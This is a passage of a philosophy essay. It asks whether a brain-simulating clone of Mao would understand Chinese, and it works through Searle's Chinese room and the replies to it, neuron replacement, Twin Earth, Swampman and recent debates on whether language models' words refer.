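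The conclusion is about programs by themselves, but the clone's program runs on a supercomputer, a physical object with many properties that the program doesn't specify. Some of these properties might produce understanding. Searle answers that any such properties are irrelevant to the program, because we can always run it on something that lacks them. He mentions Joseph Weizenbaum's design for a computer made from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. This is a good reason to deny that the program alone would explain the clone's understanding, but it doesn't show that the clone has none. Margaret Boden also objects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a program is more than syntax because it makes a particular machine do things. The four lines don't rule out that what the clone's program makes the supercomputer do causes understanding, even if running the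 same program on toilet paper would not.

To conclude that the clone doesn't understand, Searle therefore also needs to show that the supercomputer lacks whatever causes understanding in brains. He comes closest to arguing for this when he discusses a program that copies a brain.

### The brain simulator and the water pipes

Schank's program worked nothing like a brain. In the brain simulator reply, researchers at Berkeley and MIT suggested to Searle that a program might understand if it simulated the actual sequence of neuron firings, synapse by synapse, in the brain of a native Chinese speaker who is reading stories and answering questions about them. The program could even run many processes in parallel, as brains do. The researchers asked whether we could deny that this machine understands the stories without also denying that the Chinese speaker does. Their example is the same as the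 clone case, except that the simulated brain has no body.

Searle first calls the brain simulator reply an odd one for a supporter of strong AI to make. Strong AI was attractive because it held that the mind relates to the brain as a program relates to hardware, so we could understand the mind without doing neurophysiology. If we have to copy the brain first, he says, we might as well not bother with AI. This is a reasonable complaint about a research programme, but the functionalist who defends the silicon clone hasn't promised that we could do without neurophysiology. She can say that the level of neurons is the one that matters, and that the clone understands whether or not anyone can explain how.

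Searle's main answer is another thought experiment, in which the man now operates an elaborate set of water pipes with valves. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When a question comes in, the man looks up in his English instructions which valves to turn on and off, and after all the right "firings" the answer comes out at the far end. Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He thinks it absurd to say that the two together understand it, and adds that the man could in principle go through all the firings in his imagination, without the pipes.

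The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Searle's evidence has changed from the original Chinese room. There, he could appeal to his own experience of following the rules without understanding. The man at the valves only helps run the system, so his failure to understand Chinese is little evidence about whether the system does, and we have to rely on the feeling that plumbing can't understand anything. Leibniz relied on a similar feeling in the *Monadology*, where he imagined a thinking machine enlarged until we could walk around inside it as in a mill. He wrote that we would find parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. But a visitor to an enlarged brain would not find an understanding of Chinese among the neurons either, even if the brain's owner spoke it fluently. Leibniz could accept this because he thought that no mechanism could perceive, but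 Searle can't, since he thinks that brains cause understanding.

Our intuitions about the pipes are also probably based on picturing far too few of them. Churchland and Churchland estimate that a human brain has at least 10¹⁴ connections. If the man turned one valve per second without sleeping, he would need about three million years to turn each of them once.

If the argument works, it applies to more than software. The pipes have a physical connection for every synapse, so they resemble the artificial-brain clone more than the clone whose neurons are numbers in a computer's memory. We could make the resemblance closer by removing the man and letting the water pressure in one pipe open the valves of the next. Searle would hardly change his mind, since he counts water pipes among the "wrong kind of stuff" to have intentionality. His objection to the pipes is about what they are made of, and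 it would apply even if no program were involved.

Searle also considers a robot with a brain-shaped computer in its skull. The computer simulates all the synapses of a human brain, and the robot behaves exactly like a person. Searle agrees that it would be rational, even irresistible, to think the robot had intentional states, as long as we knew nothing more about it. Once we learned that its behaviour came from a formal program, and that the physical properties of its parts didn't matter, we would change our minds and regard it as an ingenious dummy. He says we still attribute intentional states to dogs and monkeys because they behave sensibly and are made of similar stuff to ourselves.

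Searle's reason for changing our minds about the robot is that we would no longer need to mention understanding to explain its behaviour. But a complete neuroscience could presumably explain Mao's speech by describing how each neuron makes others fire, without mentioning understanding, and we wouldn't conclude that Mao is a dummy. Ray Kurzweil similarly argues that Searle's reasoning would show that human brains can't understand, because they work by adjusting concentrations of chemicals that are meaningless in themselves. Searle can reply that we already know that brains produce understanding. But then the only objection to the robot is that we don't know that its computer does too.

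### Causal powers

Searle argues that the program simulates the wrong things about the brain. It reproduces the pattern of the firings but leaves out the brain's causal powers, including its ability to produce states with meaning. He compares understanding to lactation and photosynthesis. Nobody thinks a computer simulation of these processes would produce milk or sugar, and he sees no reason to expect a simulation of the brain to produce understanding. This view is the core of his biological naturalism.

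The phrase "causal powers" could refer to two things: neurons' power to make other neurons fire and, if Searle is right, their power to produce understanding. In gradual replacement, the chips have the first power by stipulation, so he must be denying that they have the second. He says that any mechanism that can produce intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and calls this a trivial consequence of the fact that brains produce it. He is right that it is trivial, since it means only that whatever produces understanding must be able to produce it. We can't use it to find out whether the clone understands, because we would have to know whether the supercomputer produces understanding before we could say whether it has the required powers. Milk doesn't present this problem, because we can observe directly whether any has been produced.

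Churchland and Churchland ask which of the brain's powers an artificial mind would need. A brain can smell bad when it rots, harbour slow viruses and turn yellow when stained with horseradish peroxidase, but Searle surely doesn't require an artificial mind to do these things. He must mean the powers relevant to conscious intelligence, and they think we can identify these only through research. They give the example of Carver Mead's group at the California Institute of Technology, which built an artificial retina and cochlea out of electronic circuits, modelled on a cat's retina and a barn owl's cochlea. The chips contained no neurochemicals, yet they responded to real light and sound in real time, with output very similar to that of the organs.

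The artificial retina shows that some of the nervous system's work doesn't require its chemistry. Searle could accept this without changing his position, because a retina doesn't understand what it transmits, and Churchland and Churchland themselves say that the artificial one doesn't see. But it does give him some reason to explain why understanding should be different.

### What Searle concedes

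Searle says that machines can obviously think, because brains are machines, though he is often taken to deny it. He thinks an artificial machine could think too if it had a nervous system sufficiently like ours, with neurons, axons and dendrites. He also allows that Martians might have minds even if their brains were made of something else, and he treats this as an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could take place without chlorophyll. He even agrees that a digital computer can think, if "digital computer" means anything we can correctly describe as running a program, since people fit that description and they think. But he denies that anything could understand *solely* because it runs the right program.

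Searle did not object to the suggestion that engineers might one day build devices with whatever causal processes intentionality requires, except that this would no longer be strong AI as its supporters had defined it. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he calls it "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon alone could duplicate the causal powers of neurons. But he presents this as an empirical claim that nobody could establish by reasoning alone, and he accepts that a silicon brain with a normal mental life is logically possible.

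By Searle's own standards, therefore, the artificial-brain clone would understand if its artificial neurons had the relevant powers. So would the clone proper if the supercomputer had them, although he would insist that the program alone did not explain this. He argues that copying Mao's neurons in software does not guarantee understanding. The claim that neither clone in fact understands is a prediction, and its plausibility depends on a science of the brain that he agrees we don't yet have.

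### The patient with silicon chips

Searle gives his opinion about silicon while discussing a version of gradual replacement. A patient's brain is deteriorating and he is slowly going blind. As a last resort, doctors plug silicon chips into his visual cortex, and to everyone's amazement his sight returns. The deterioration continues, and so does the surgery, until his skull contains nothing but chips, which he can hear rattling when he shakes his head. Searle describes three possible outcomes:

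- The patient's thoughts, experiences and memories continue as before, and so does his behaviour. In this case, the chips have duplicated the brain's power to cause a mental life.
- His behaviour stays the same while his experience shrinks to nothing. When the doctors hold up a red object, he wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice say, out of his control, that he sees something red.
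- His mental life continues, but he gradually loses the ability to act on it. He ends up completely paralysed and listens to the doctors deciding that he is brain dead. (Searle notes that something similar happens to real patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, who can be paralysed and fully conscious.)

From these he concludes that consciousness and behaviour are independent. If the brain's capacity to cause consciousness is distinct from its capacity to move the body, each could exist without the other, so behaviour is neither sufficient nor necessary for a mental life. He supports this with a story about factory robots that are conscious and miserable. Out of pity, engineers replace them with robots made of different hardware, which do the work equally well but feel nothing.

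A functionalist can accept all of this and still believe that the clone understands. Her argument depends on the clone having the same organisation as Mao at the level of neurons, so the factory robots, which need only match in behaviour, are no counterexample. Paralysis is also irrelevant to the clone, because in gradual replacement the muscles keep receiving the same signals. This leaves the unchanged patient and the one whose conscious experience shrinks. Searle says only that both are conceivable, and he does not argue here that the second would actually happen.

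Chalmers replies that nothing in a system organised like Mao could hold the shrinking patient's extra belief, and this reply is especially awkward for Searle. About halfway through the surgery, the patient thinks "I can't see anything", although his remaining neurons are firing exactly as they would have without it. That is strange if the firing of neurons causes thoughts. If instead the patient doesn't notice his loss, he becomes like Joe, who is wrong about his own experience.

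Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, challenges a different step, Searle's claim that in the second outcome the chips have failed to duplicate the power to produce conscious states. Dennett replies that the original patient might be dying while a new consciousness takes over his body. The new consciousness would then be the one reporting a red object, using the patient's name, memories and skills. Searle can't rule this out as inconceivable, since he has already granted that a silicon mind is logically possible. We overlook this possibility because Searle tells us to imagine everything from the patient's point of view, and the patient would know no more about the newcomer than the doctors do.

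This matters more for the clone than for the patient, because the clone is a new individual from the start and doesn't need to inherit anybody's consciousness. Even if we knew that Mao would not survive having his neurons replaced, we wouldn't know whether the resulting speaker understood Chinese.

### Memorising the system

A common first reaction to the Chinese room, known as the systems reply, is that the whole system might understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. The system includes the man, the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. Searle responds by imagining that the man memorises everything and does all the calculations in his head, so that he can leave the room and work outdoors. The man still doesn't understand Chinese, and according to Searle neither does the system, "because there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him".

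The last step assumes that if the whole man can't do something, no part of him can. Jack Copeland objects that parts of our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, although most of us could not solve one if asked (cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Similarly, something inside the man might understand Chinese even though he does not.

Searle considers the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one for each language, and replies that they are nothing alike. He says the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. This is quite convincing for a program that answers questions about restaurants. But suppose that the man is Searle himself, and that he has memorised a simulation of Mao's brain. David Cole points out that a proper conversation includes questions such as "How tall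 are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" If we ask these in Chinese, the answers give Mao's height and the breakfast that Mao remembers, but if we ask them in English, they give Searle's. Cole concludes that if anybody understands the Chinese questions, it is a second person with his own beliefs and memories, so Searle's failure to understand them is no evidence that nobody does. Philosophers call this the virtual mind reply.

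The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a person's calculations could give rise to an understanding that never affects his own consciousness. The idea is strange, but so is the situation, because the man has to keep track of as many simulated neurons as his own brain contains. Sprevak objects to the assumption that a person could run any program, and this may well be one that a person couldn't run. If we instead imagine a being with enough memory, we can't be confident about what its mind would be like.

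Searle also complains that the systems reply begs the question, since its supporters have no reason to say that the system understands except that it gives the right answers. If an input, an output and a program in between were enough, he argues, we could find understanding in the stomach, which also processes information at some level of description. This is a fair point against anyone who relies on the Turing test, which a machine passes if its conversation could pass for a person's. The clone's defender has a better reason, which is that Mao understands and the simulated neurons affect one another as his do. No stomach is organised that way. The clone's supercomputer also contains no man whose ignorance could count as evidence. This exchange therefore doesn't prove that the clone fails to understand, but the functionalist still has to show that Mao's organisation is what makes him understand.

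### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland agree with Searle that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese. They took the poor performance of symbol-manipulating programs at the time on tasks like recognising objects as a sign that such programs have the wrong structure for understanding. But they deny that Searle has shown that the room doesn't understand. In their view, his third premise carries "90 percent of the weight" of his conclusion, and anyone who believes in strong AI will reject that premise. Strong AI is the hypothesis that the right syntax, with the right connections to inputs and outputs, produces semantics.

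To show how a thought experiment can make a false premise attractive, they invent a parallel argument. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Their imagined critic argues that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces by themselves are not sufficient for luminance, so electricity and magnetism are not sufficient for light. As evidence, he describes a man waving a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell, this creates electromagnetic waves, but the room stays pitch-black.

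Maxwell would still have been right. The man moves his magnet too slowly by a factor of about 10¹⁵. At one movement per second, each electromagnetic wave is some 300,000 kilometres long, and no human eye could detect it. Maxwell could have explained this, but the critic would have laughed at the idea of invisible light and insisted that the magnet's speed was irrelevant. Research comparing the behaviour of electromagnetic waves with that of light settled the matter. Churchland and Churchland conclude that Searle's third premise may be true but that he is in no position to know it, especially while we understand so little about how brains produce meaning.

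Searle can answer that light waves are physical and have effects, whereas a program by itself has no causal power except to bring about its own next stage. Light therefore had a physical explanation waiting to be discovered, while syntax has none. This difference is real, but it applies to programs in the abstract. The clone is a running machine, and there is plenty to discover about what such machines do.

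The comparison with light has another weakness, which is more serious for the clone. Physicists could measure the speed of electromagnetic waves and compare it with the speed of light, but it is much less clear what we could measure in the clone, since everyone agrees that it already behaves exactly as Mao would. If the third premise is an empirical claim, we would like to know what observation could refute it. Churchland and Churchland expect a theory of meaning to come out of neuroscience, and we might learn from it whether it matters that the clone's neurons are simulated. Until then, the luminous room removes one reason to deny that the clone understands, but it doesn't give us a reason to think that it does.

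Searle later extended his argument to machines built like brains. He imagined a gymnasium full of people who form a network, similar to Block's China brain but smaller. Copeland (1993), in *The curious case of the Chinese gym*, rejects this extension as a fallacy. Churchland and Churchland object, much as Cole did with his conscious neurons, that the people's lack of understanding doesn't show that the whole network lacks it. They add that with one person per neuron and a child running along each connection, the simulation would need the populations of more than 10,000 earths. They think we should assume by default that it would think if someone did build it with every pathway copied from a human brain.

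Their reasons fit the artificial-brain clone better than the clone simulated on a supercomputer, so they may not say the same about both. They believe in machines whose many parts really work in parallel, and they contrast Mead's chips with "mere simulations in a minicomputer". The supercomputer manipulates symbols to calculate what a network of neurons would do. The two sides would disagree about whether this makes it a brainlike machine or an ordinary machine with a brainlike program.

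### From the brain to the room

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant of gradual replacement in which a disease disables one of Otto's neurons. Surgeons install an artificial neuron beside it, which John Searle controls by radio from the Chinese room. When Otto's other neurons stimulate the artificial neuron, a light goes on in the room. Searle looks up what to do and operates switches, and the artificial neuron releases the same chemicals that the old one would have released. The question is whether Otto would notice any difference as the disease spreads and Searle takes over more and more neurons.

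Chalmers imagines a series of steps that turns a Chinese speaker's brain into a room like Searle's. Tiny people, whom he calls demons, replace the neurons and then merge their jobs. When one demon takes over its neighbour's work, it has to remember two states instead of one, so it writes them down. It no longer signals to the neighbour but changes a mark on paper. At the end, a single demon updates billions of marks, each according to the rules for the corresponding neuron. To an observer, the demon looks like a man in a room full of symbols, following instructions he needn't understand.

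If Chalmers is right that experience survives every step, the final room contains a conscious Chinese speaker distinct from the demon, who only helps to bring about the changes from one mark to the next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers suggests that we could regard the room as "two mental systems realized within the same physical space". The demon's ignorance of Chinese would then matter no more than a single neuron's.

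The route doesn't end at the room Searle described in 1980, where a man followed rules for answering questions about stories and nothing in those rules corresponded to anyone's neurons. So one can accept everything Chalmers says and still agree with Searle about Schank's program. Like the fading argument, the route is also less convincing for meaning than for experience.

In Chalmers's argument, replacing neurons with demons changes the brain's material but keeps a separate physical part for every neuron, as in the artificial-brain clone. Merging the demons removes those separate parts and leaves a record on paper that one demon keeps up to date, which is roughly how a supercomputer simulates a brain. Chalmers thus gives defenders of the software clone the premise they were missing, that a mind can survive the loss of the brain's physical layout. Someone who thinks the marks on paper only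 describe neurons, and do not affect one another, will say that the organisation disappears during the merging.

Searle could place the loss of understanding in either half of the route, but both choices create a problem for him. If understanding disappears while demons are replacing neurons, there is not yet a single program for someone to follow, so the distinction between syntax and semantics doesn't explain the loss. He would have to rely on the claim that only certain materials have the right causal powers, which he supports mainly with the feeling that water pipes can't understand. If understanding disappears during the merging, the reason could be that a program has replaced a working network. But then the network of demons understood Chinese, and Searle would have to explain why a network of water pipes could not.

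## Whether meaning depends on history and surroundings

Functionalists and Searle disagree about what a mind needs, but both look for it inside the speaker. Externalists think that what her words mean also depends on where she lives and how she acquired them. If they are right, two speakers could be exactly alike on the inside and still talk about different things. An exact copy of Mao's brain may then not be enough to make the clone's words mean what Mao's do.

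### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of ‘meaning’*, argued for externalism by describing Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is another compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. The two liquids look and taste the same, and in 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told them apart. Oscar₁ lives on Earth and has a duplicate on Twin Earth, Oscar₂, with the same thoughts and feelings. Putnam claims that when they say "water", Oscar₁ refers to H₂O and Oscar₂ to XYZ. If Oscar₁ visited Twin Earth and called the liquid in a lake "water", he would be wrong, although scientists would not discover this for about fifty years.

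Strictly, the two Oscars can't be exact duplicates, because human bodies contain a lot of water. A simulated brain avoids this problem, since we could run the same simulation of Mao on a supercomputer on each planet.

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) reject the suggestion that "water" referred to both liquids in 1750, because chemists discovered what water was made of and did not change what the word meant. Searle, by contrast, thinks that after the discovery we could either restrict "water" to H₂O or keep using it for anything with the familiar properties. He finds the second choice more plausible for Twin Earth, since otherwise everything made with water there, including the ice cream, would also have to count as something different. So his doubts about the clone do not come from externalism.

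### Chains of naming

Saul Kripke made a similar case about names in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). He proposed that somebody first gives a person a name, which then passes from speaker to speaker. On his account, someone who picks up the name this way refers to that person, even if most of what she believes about the person is false. Many philosophers had thought instead that a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs about its bearer.

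In an example from Mandelkern and Linzen, a student called Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which claims that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano. If his word "Peano" referred to whoever fitted his belief, it would refer to Gödel and the message would be true. Luke's message is about Peano because the name reached Luke through a chain of speakers that leads back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their pattern wouldn't be about Peano, because nothing would connect it to him.

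### Swampman

Unlike Luke and the Oscars, the duplicate that Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 has no past. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby, and by coincidence turns the tree into a physical replica of him. In the passage that Language Log's *Retraction Watch* quotes, the replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and moves into his house, and no one notices a difference. Davidson argues that Swampman can't recognise people it has never met. Nor does Davidson see how its sounds could mean anything or how it could have any thoughts.

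Many philosophers have the opposite intuition, that a randomly formed duplicate of a normal human would have states with content. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* calls them "Swampman intuitionists".

Ruth Millikan had described an accidental double in 1984 and also denied that it would have beliefs or hopes. Davidson was concerned with Swampman's missing personal past, while she was mainly concerned with his missing evolutionary past. Her argument depends on the idea that functions come from history. Coelho Mollo and Millière (*The Vector Grounding Problem*, 2023) illustrate this with the heart. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, which is why hearts exist today. A brain state can also have the function of carrying information about edges or kettles because evolution or learning selected it for doing so. This makes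 mistakes possible. If the state occurs when no kettle is present, it fails to perform its function and so misrepresents the world.

Nothing selected the states in Swampman's brain, so they have no function that they could fail to perform. *On Swampkinds* (Millikan, 2014) concludes that if his brain would make good cannibal soup, that is as much its function as thinking. Millikan adds that an activity without any purpose is not thinking.

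Millikan believes that the question about Swampman is more than a dispute about the word "thinking". She contrasts it with William James's story about campers who argued over whether one of them had gone around a squirrel that kept to the far side of a tree, always facing him as he circled it. He had gone around it in one sense and not in another, and there was nothing further to discover. She thinks the question about Swampman is different because it affects what we can learn from studying people. Humans resemble one another because they inherit copies of genes from the same pool and natural selection removes many of the harmful variants. So if humans generally salivate at the smell of food, Davidson probably does too. Swampman also salivates if Davidson does, but only because we have stipulated that they match, and no process connects Swampman with humans in general.

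This reason for excluding Swampman does not apply to the clone, because the clone was copied from Mao. If Mao had grown up speaking Portuguese, the clone would speak Portuguese, whereas the lightning would have produced the same Swampman no matter what Davidson had been like. Causal processes connect humans in general to Mao, and Mao to the clone, so by Millikan's own standard we could learn something about the clone's mind by studying people. One could also argue that the clone's simulated neurons inherit the functions of Mao's. A stricter externalist might still insist that the clone must acquire its own functions by learning.

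Gradual replacement raises fewer difficulties because it leaves Mao's personal history unbroken. An externalist may still wonder whether a chip can take over a neuron's evolved function, but engineers built each chip to do that neuron's job, and an artefact's function comes from what people made it to do.

### Three words on the first day

As a child, Mao had a teacher called Lin. The clone says on its first morning that Lin was strict. It has never met her, though it seems to remember her voice.

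If a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, the clone would have trouble referring to Lin. It thinks of her as "the woman who taught me to read", but nobody taught the clone to read. On Kripke's account, a speaker can be wrong about such things and still refer to Lin, provided that the right causal chain connects the speaker's use of the name to her. Whether the clone's use has such a chain depends on whether copying Mao's brain counts as a link.

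There is a good case that the clone's use of the name refers to Lin. The clone uses the name because Mao used it, and Mao used it because of Lin. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that when someone photocopies a text, nobody doubts that the copy means what the original meant. But a photocopier doesn't understand the letters it copies, so this comparison supports only the claim that the clone's words refer. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish that claim from the further claim that the speaker refers.

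An opponent can object that Kripke required more than causation. Someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker he got it from. If he hears "Napoleon" and gives that name to his pet aardvark, he starts a new chain. The clone didn't exist during the scan, so it couldn't have intended anything then. But most speakers never consciously form such an intention. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that speakers need at most an implicit intention to use the word as their community does, and that even small children have this. The clone has a copy of whatever state plays this part in Mao. The opponent may answer that we can't call the copied state an intention until we know that it has content. This is fair, but it applies to every state the clone has, so it gives no special reason to doubt that the name refers.

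For ordinary names, the dispute soon hardly matters. Once someone mentions Lin to the clone, it can pick up the name from them, just as Luke picked up "Peano" from one sentence. The dispute does matter for a name that nobody else uses. Suppose that as a boy Mao secretly called his teacher Lin "the Heron" and never told anyone. If the clone says that the Heron was strict, only the copying could connect the word to Lin. Mao would know at once whom the clone meant, and it would be odd to tell him that the clone meant no one.

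The clone also asks for a glass of water. On Earth, the copying, the local taps and the other speakers all connect this word to H₂O. To separate these influences, suppose engineers send the scan by radio to Twin Earth and start the clone there. Its word "water" still descends from a word for H₂O, but everything people there call water is XYZ.

Millikan discusses a similar case in which someone secretly moves Putnam to Twin Earth. She maintains that only history can determine reference, because a thinker's present abilities to respond to things and act on them don't even narrow it down. If the clone inherits Mao's history, it is asking for something the planet doesn't have, and it is mistaken when it calls the liquid in its glass "water". If the clone doesn't inherit that history, the word has no definite reference until the clone has a history of its own. In either case, the word would presumably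 refer to XYZ after the clone had spent many years drinking and discussing it.

The meaning of "seven", by contrast, depends on how we use the word. We infer, for example, that seven comes after six and that seven cups plus another cup are eight cups. Nobody pointed to the number seven and named it, and Twin Earth has no different seven for the word to refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that such inferences may be all there is to the meaning of logical words such as "and", though they think these words form only a small part of language. Some uses of number words can be expressed in logical words too. "There are exactly two cups" means that there is a cup, that there is another, and that every cup is one of these. A longer sentence of the same kind works for seven. The clone makes all the inferences with "seven" that Mao would make, so it is difficult to see what a longer past could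 add.

Millikan would probably not accept this for Swampman, because she thinks nothing determines whether he uses his brain correctly. If he counted "six, eight", we could only say that he differed from us. Someone who thinks the clone inherits no functions from Mao would have to say the same about the clone.

### A body or only text

Functionalists might hope that a body would connect the clone's words to the world. Researchers at Yale suggested something similar in response to Searle, in what is known as the robot reply. They proposed putting a computer inside a robot, where it would control a television camera, arms and legs so that the robot could see, walk about and hammer nails. They thought that such a robot would really understand, unlike a program that only receives and returns symbols to answer questions about restaurants.

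According to Searle, people who give the robot reply concede that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, since they add causal relations with the outside world. He also thinks the addition doesn't help. He imagines the man from the Chinese room sitting inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols the man receives now come from the robot's camera, and some of those he hands out move its arms and legs, but he doesn't know this. He still only matches shapes, and he understands no more Chinese than before.

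An externalist can accept the first objection, because she doesn't think symbols alone are enough. She has a good answer to the second, which assumes that a connection with the world is useless unless the man knows about it. Luke doesn't know how the name "Peano" reached him, and is even wrong about whom it traces back to, but he still refers to Peano. The man's ignorance therefore doesn't show that the robot's symbols fail to refer. It may show that he doesn't understand them, but he is only one part of the robot.

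The robot reply has another weakness. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that connecting the word "kettle" to a camera image of a kettle inside the robot links one representation to another and leaves open what makes the image an image of a kettle. A body may help a system learn about kettles, but they conclude that embodiment is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

This matters for the version of the clone that has no body and receives only text. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a man called Izzy who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, with a screen that shows text and lets him reply with his brainwaves. He somehow learns to use it well and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" They think Izzy would have joined our linguistic community, and that when he wrote "Peano", the name would refer to Peano.

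If Izzy can refer to things, so can the text-only clone, which has Mao's apparent memories of filling and emptying kettles, something Izzy has never seen. But the clone can't keep track of the kettle in the next room. When a visitor types "The kettle is boiling", the clone can work out that there will soon be tea, but it can't listen for the whistle or turn off the gas, and it depends on the visitor to know which kettle they are talking about. This limits what the clone can find out and do, but a person lying in a dark room and reading messages on a phone is in much the same position, and we don't doubt that she understands them.

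### The argument from identical copies

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) distinguishes two kinds of meaning that a system might grasp. Inferential meaning concerns relations among words and sentences. Someone who knows that cars are vehicles can infer from "she bought a car" that she bought a vehicle. Referential meaning concerns relations between words and the things they are about, such as "car" and cars.

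The clone has inferential meaning if Mao has it, because it makes the same inferences. History could affect only referential meaning, and Søgaard argues that assuming it does leads to absurd results.

Søgaard's first example is about language models, which learn to predict text, and chatbots, which are language models trained further on dialogue, often with human feedback. Some philosophers, including Patrick Butlin, hold that only chatbots refer to things, because only they learn from conversation with people. Søgaard imagines a language model already so good at dialogue that the further training changes nothing, so the original model, A, and the chatbot, B, are identical. People post both online, and others copy them and then copy the copies. Søgaard writes that, on Butlin's view, the copies of B understand language and the copies of A do not, although nobody could tell them apart by examining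 them.

He then extends the objection to those who think that any suitable causal history is enough. Suppose one company trains a copy of a model not to be sexist, another trains a copy of the same model to be socialist, and by chance the two resulting models are identical. Søgaard asks whether the same sentences would mean different things when produced by each model. An externalist could reply that a history counts only if it had enough influence on the model. Søgaard argues that two models might then differ in a single number at the hundredth decimal place, and only one of them would understand. The externalist could answer this as Mogensen answers the fading argument, by denying that there is an exact threshold for enough influence.

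His main objection also applies to the clone. Suppose that random errors in a supercomputer's memory happen to produce the same program and data that the engineers made by scanning Mao. Both clones say that Lin was strict. On the chain view, only the scanned clone is talking about Mao's teacher, while the other is talking about nobody.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this kind of result. In their "Swamp LLM" example, an untrained language model starts out, by coincidence, with exactly the same numbers as a trained one. They say its states refer to nothing, since no past learning connects them to the world or determines which of its outputs count as mistakes. They add that even a brief period of learning could begin to change this.

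Whether a banknote is money or a perfect forgery depends on its history, though I can see what is printed on it without knowing that history.

Two identical objects can differ in this way without absurdity, and the Oscars show that words can too. So the argument from identical copies is a weak objection to the externalist account of reference. It is stronger as an argument about understanding, because it is hard to believe that one of two identical systems understands everything it hears and the other nothing. Søgaard moves from the claim that only one model refers to the claim that only one understands. Coelho Mollo and Millière defend only the first claim, and say explicitly that they are not discussing whether language models understand.

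Søgaard still gives history some role. He thinks chains of speakers are the more natural explanation of how proper names refer, while a system's internal model of the world is the more natural explanation for colour words. But if chains determine what names refer to, two identical systems with different pasts can refer to different people. His own view therefore allows some of the differences he finds absurd in other people's views.

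Landgrebe and Smith were replying to a paper in which Søgaard imagined a radio with a one-pixel camera. The radio listens to talk shows and learns which colour words people use in similar ways. It then matches this pattern to the pattern of colours in its camera to work out which word goes with which colour. Landgrebe and Smith object that Søgaard simply assumes the radio wants to understand the world, and they hold that no machine can want anything. They also call his distinction between inferential and referential meaning "void". They argue that in people, relations among words arise from using language to talk about reality, so inferential meaning depends on referential meaning. In machines, they argue, what Søgaard calls inferential meaning is only syntax, and people project reference onto it.

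Their claim about people helps the case for the clone. The relations among its words come from Mao's decades of using them to talk about real things, not from statistics about text. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that recording a sentence breaks its immediate connection with the speaker's intentions and leaves only a trace that human readers have to interpret. Presumably they would say the same about recording a brain. But Luke's message is false whether or not anyone reads it, so writing something down doesn't seem to cut it off from what it is about. Their general claim that no machine could fully emulate a mind is a better reason to doubt the clone, but it has nothing to do with reference.

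### Referring to nothing and understanding nothing

Davidson denies that Swampman means anything by his sounds or has any thoughts. If Davidson is right, Swampman understands nothing. But someone could accept that a duplicate's names and its word "water" fail to refer and still think that it understands a good deal, because a speaker can understand language even when some of its words fail to refer.

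Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. Mandelkern and Linzen use this example of Putnam's to show that such people still refer to beeches when they say "beech", partly because they defer to experts, even though they understand little about the trees. Søgaard gives a more extreme example, a model that has learned from its training text only that a capital letter often follows a full stop. Its words have the same history as those of a much better model, but nobody would say that it understands them.

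People can also understand a word that refers to nothing. In the nineteenth century, astronomers searched for Vulcan, a planet that was supposed to orbit between Mercury and the Sun. It doesn't exist, but they understood one another's reports about it. So we can't conclude that people don't understand a word just because it doesn't refer to anything. The example doesn't prove that a speaker could understand a language in which *no* word referred to anything, since the astronomers' other words, such as "planet" and "Sun", did refer.

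Twin Earth doesn't support that inference either. In the passage reprinted in *The Pragmatism Reader from Peirce through the Present*, Putnam writes that the two Oscars "understood the term 'water' differently". He doesn't say that either failed to understand it. Some philosophers call what the Oscars' thoughts have in common "narrow content", and consider it the proper subject of psychology because it explains why both reach for a glass when thirsty. A functionalist can say that the clone shares narrow content with Mao, and let the externalist decide what the clone's words refer to.

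When the clone that random errors produced says "kettle", the word might refer to nothing in the morning but to kettles by evening, after the clone has spent the day making tea and talking to people. The clone could explain how to descale a kettle just as well in the morning as in the evening. If understanding required reference, the clone would have begun to understand its own explanation during the day, without getting any better at giving it, following it or answering questions about it. An externalist can accept this, but she then needs a reason to call what the clone gained "understanding" rather than just "reference".

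## How the clone differs from a philosophical zombie

Someone can accept that the clone's words refer to things and still doubt that it feels anything when it uses them. People often express this doubt by calling such a copy a zombie. In philosophy, though, a zombie is physically identical to a conscious human, and the clone is not. The best-known argument about zombies is also meant to refute physicalism, the view that everything, including consciousness, is physical, rather than to show that a silicon copy would lack feelings.

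### Where zombies come from

Descartes thought that a machine couldn't pass for a human being, because it couldn't use language creatively or act sensibly in every kind of situation. He attributed these abilities to an immaterial mind that acts on the body. Without such a mind, a human body might breathe, digest and perhaps walk, but it couldn't hold a conversation. So his theory didn't allow for a mindless being that behaved exactly like Mao.

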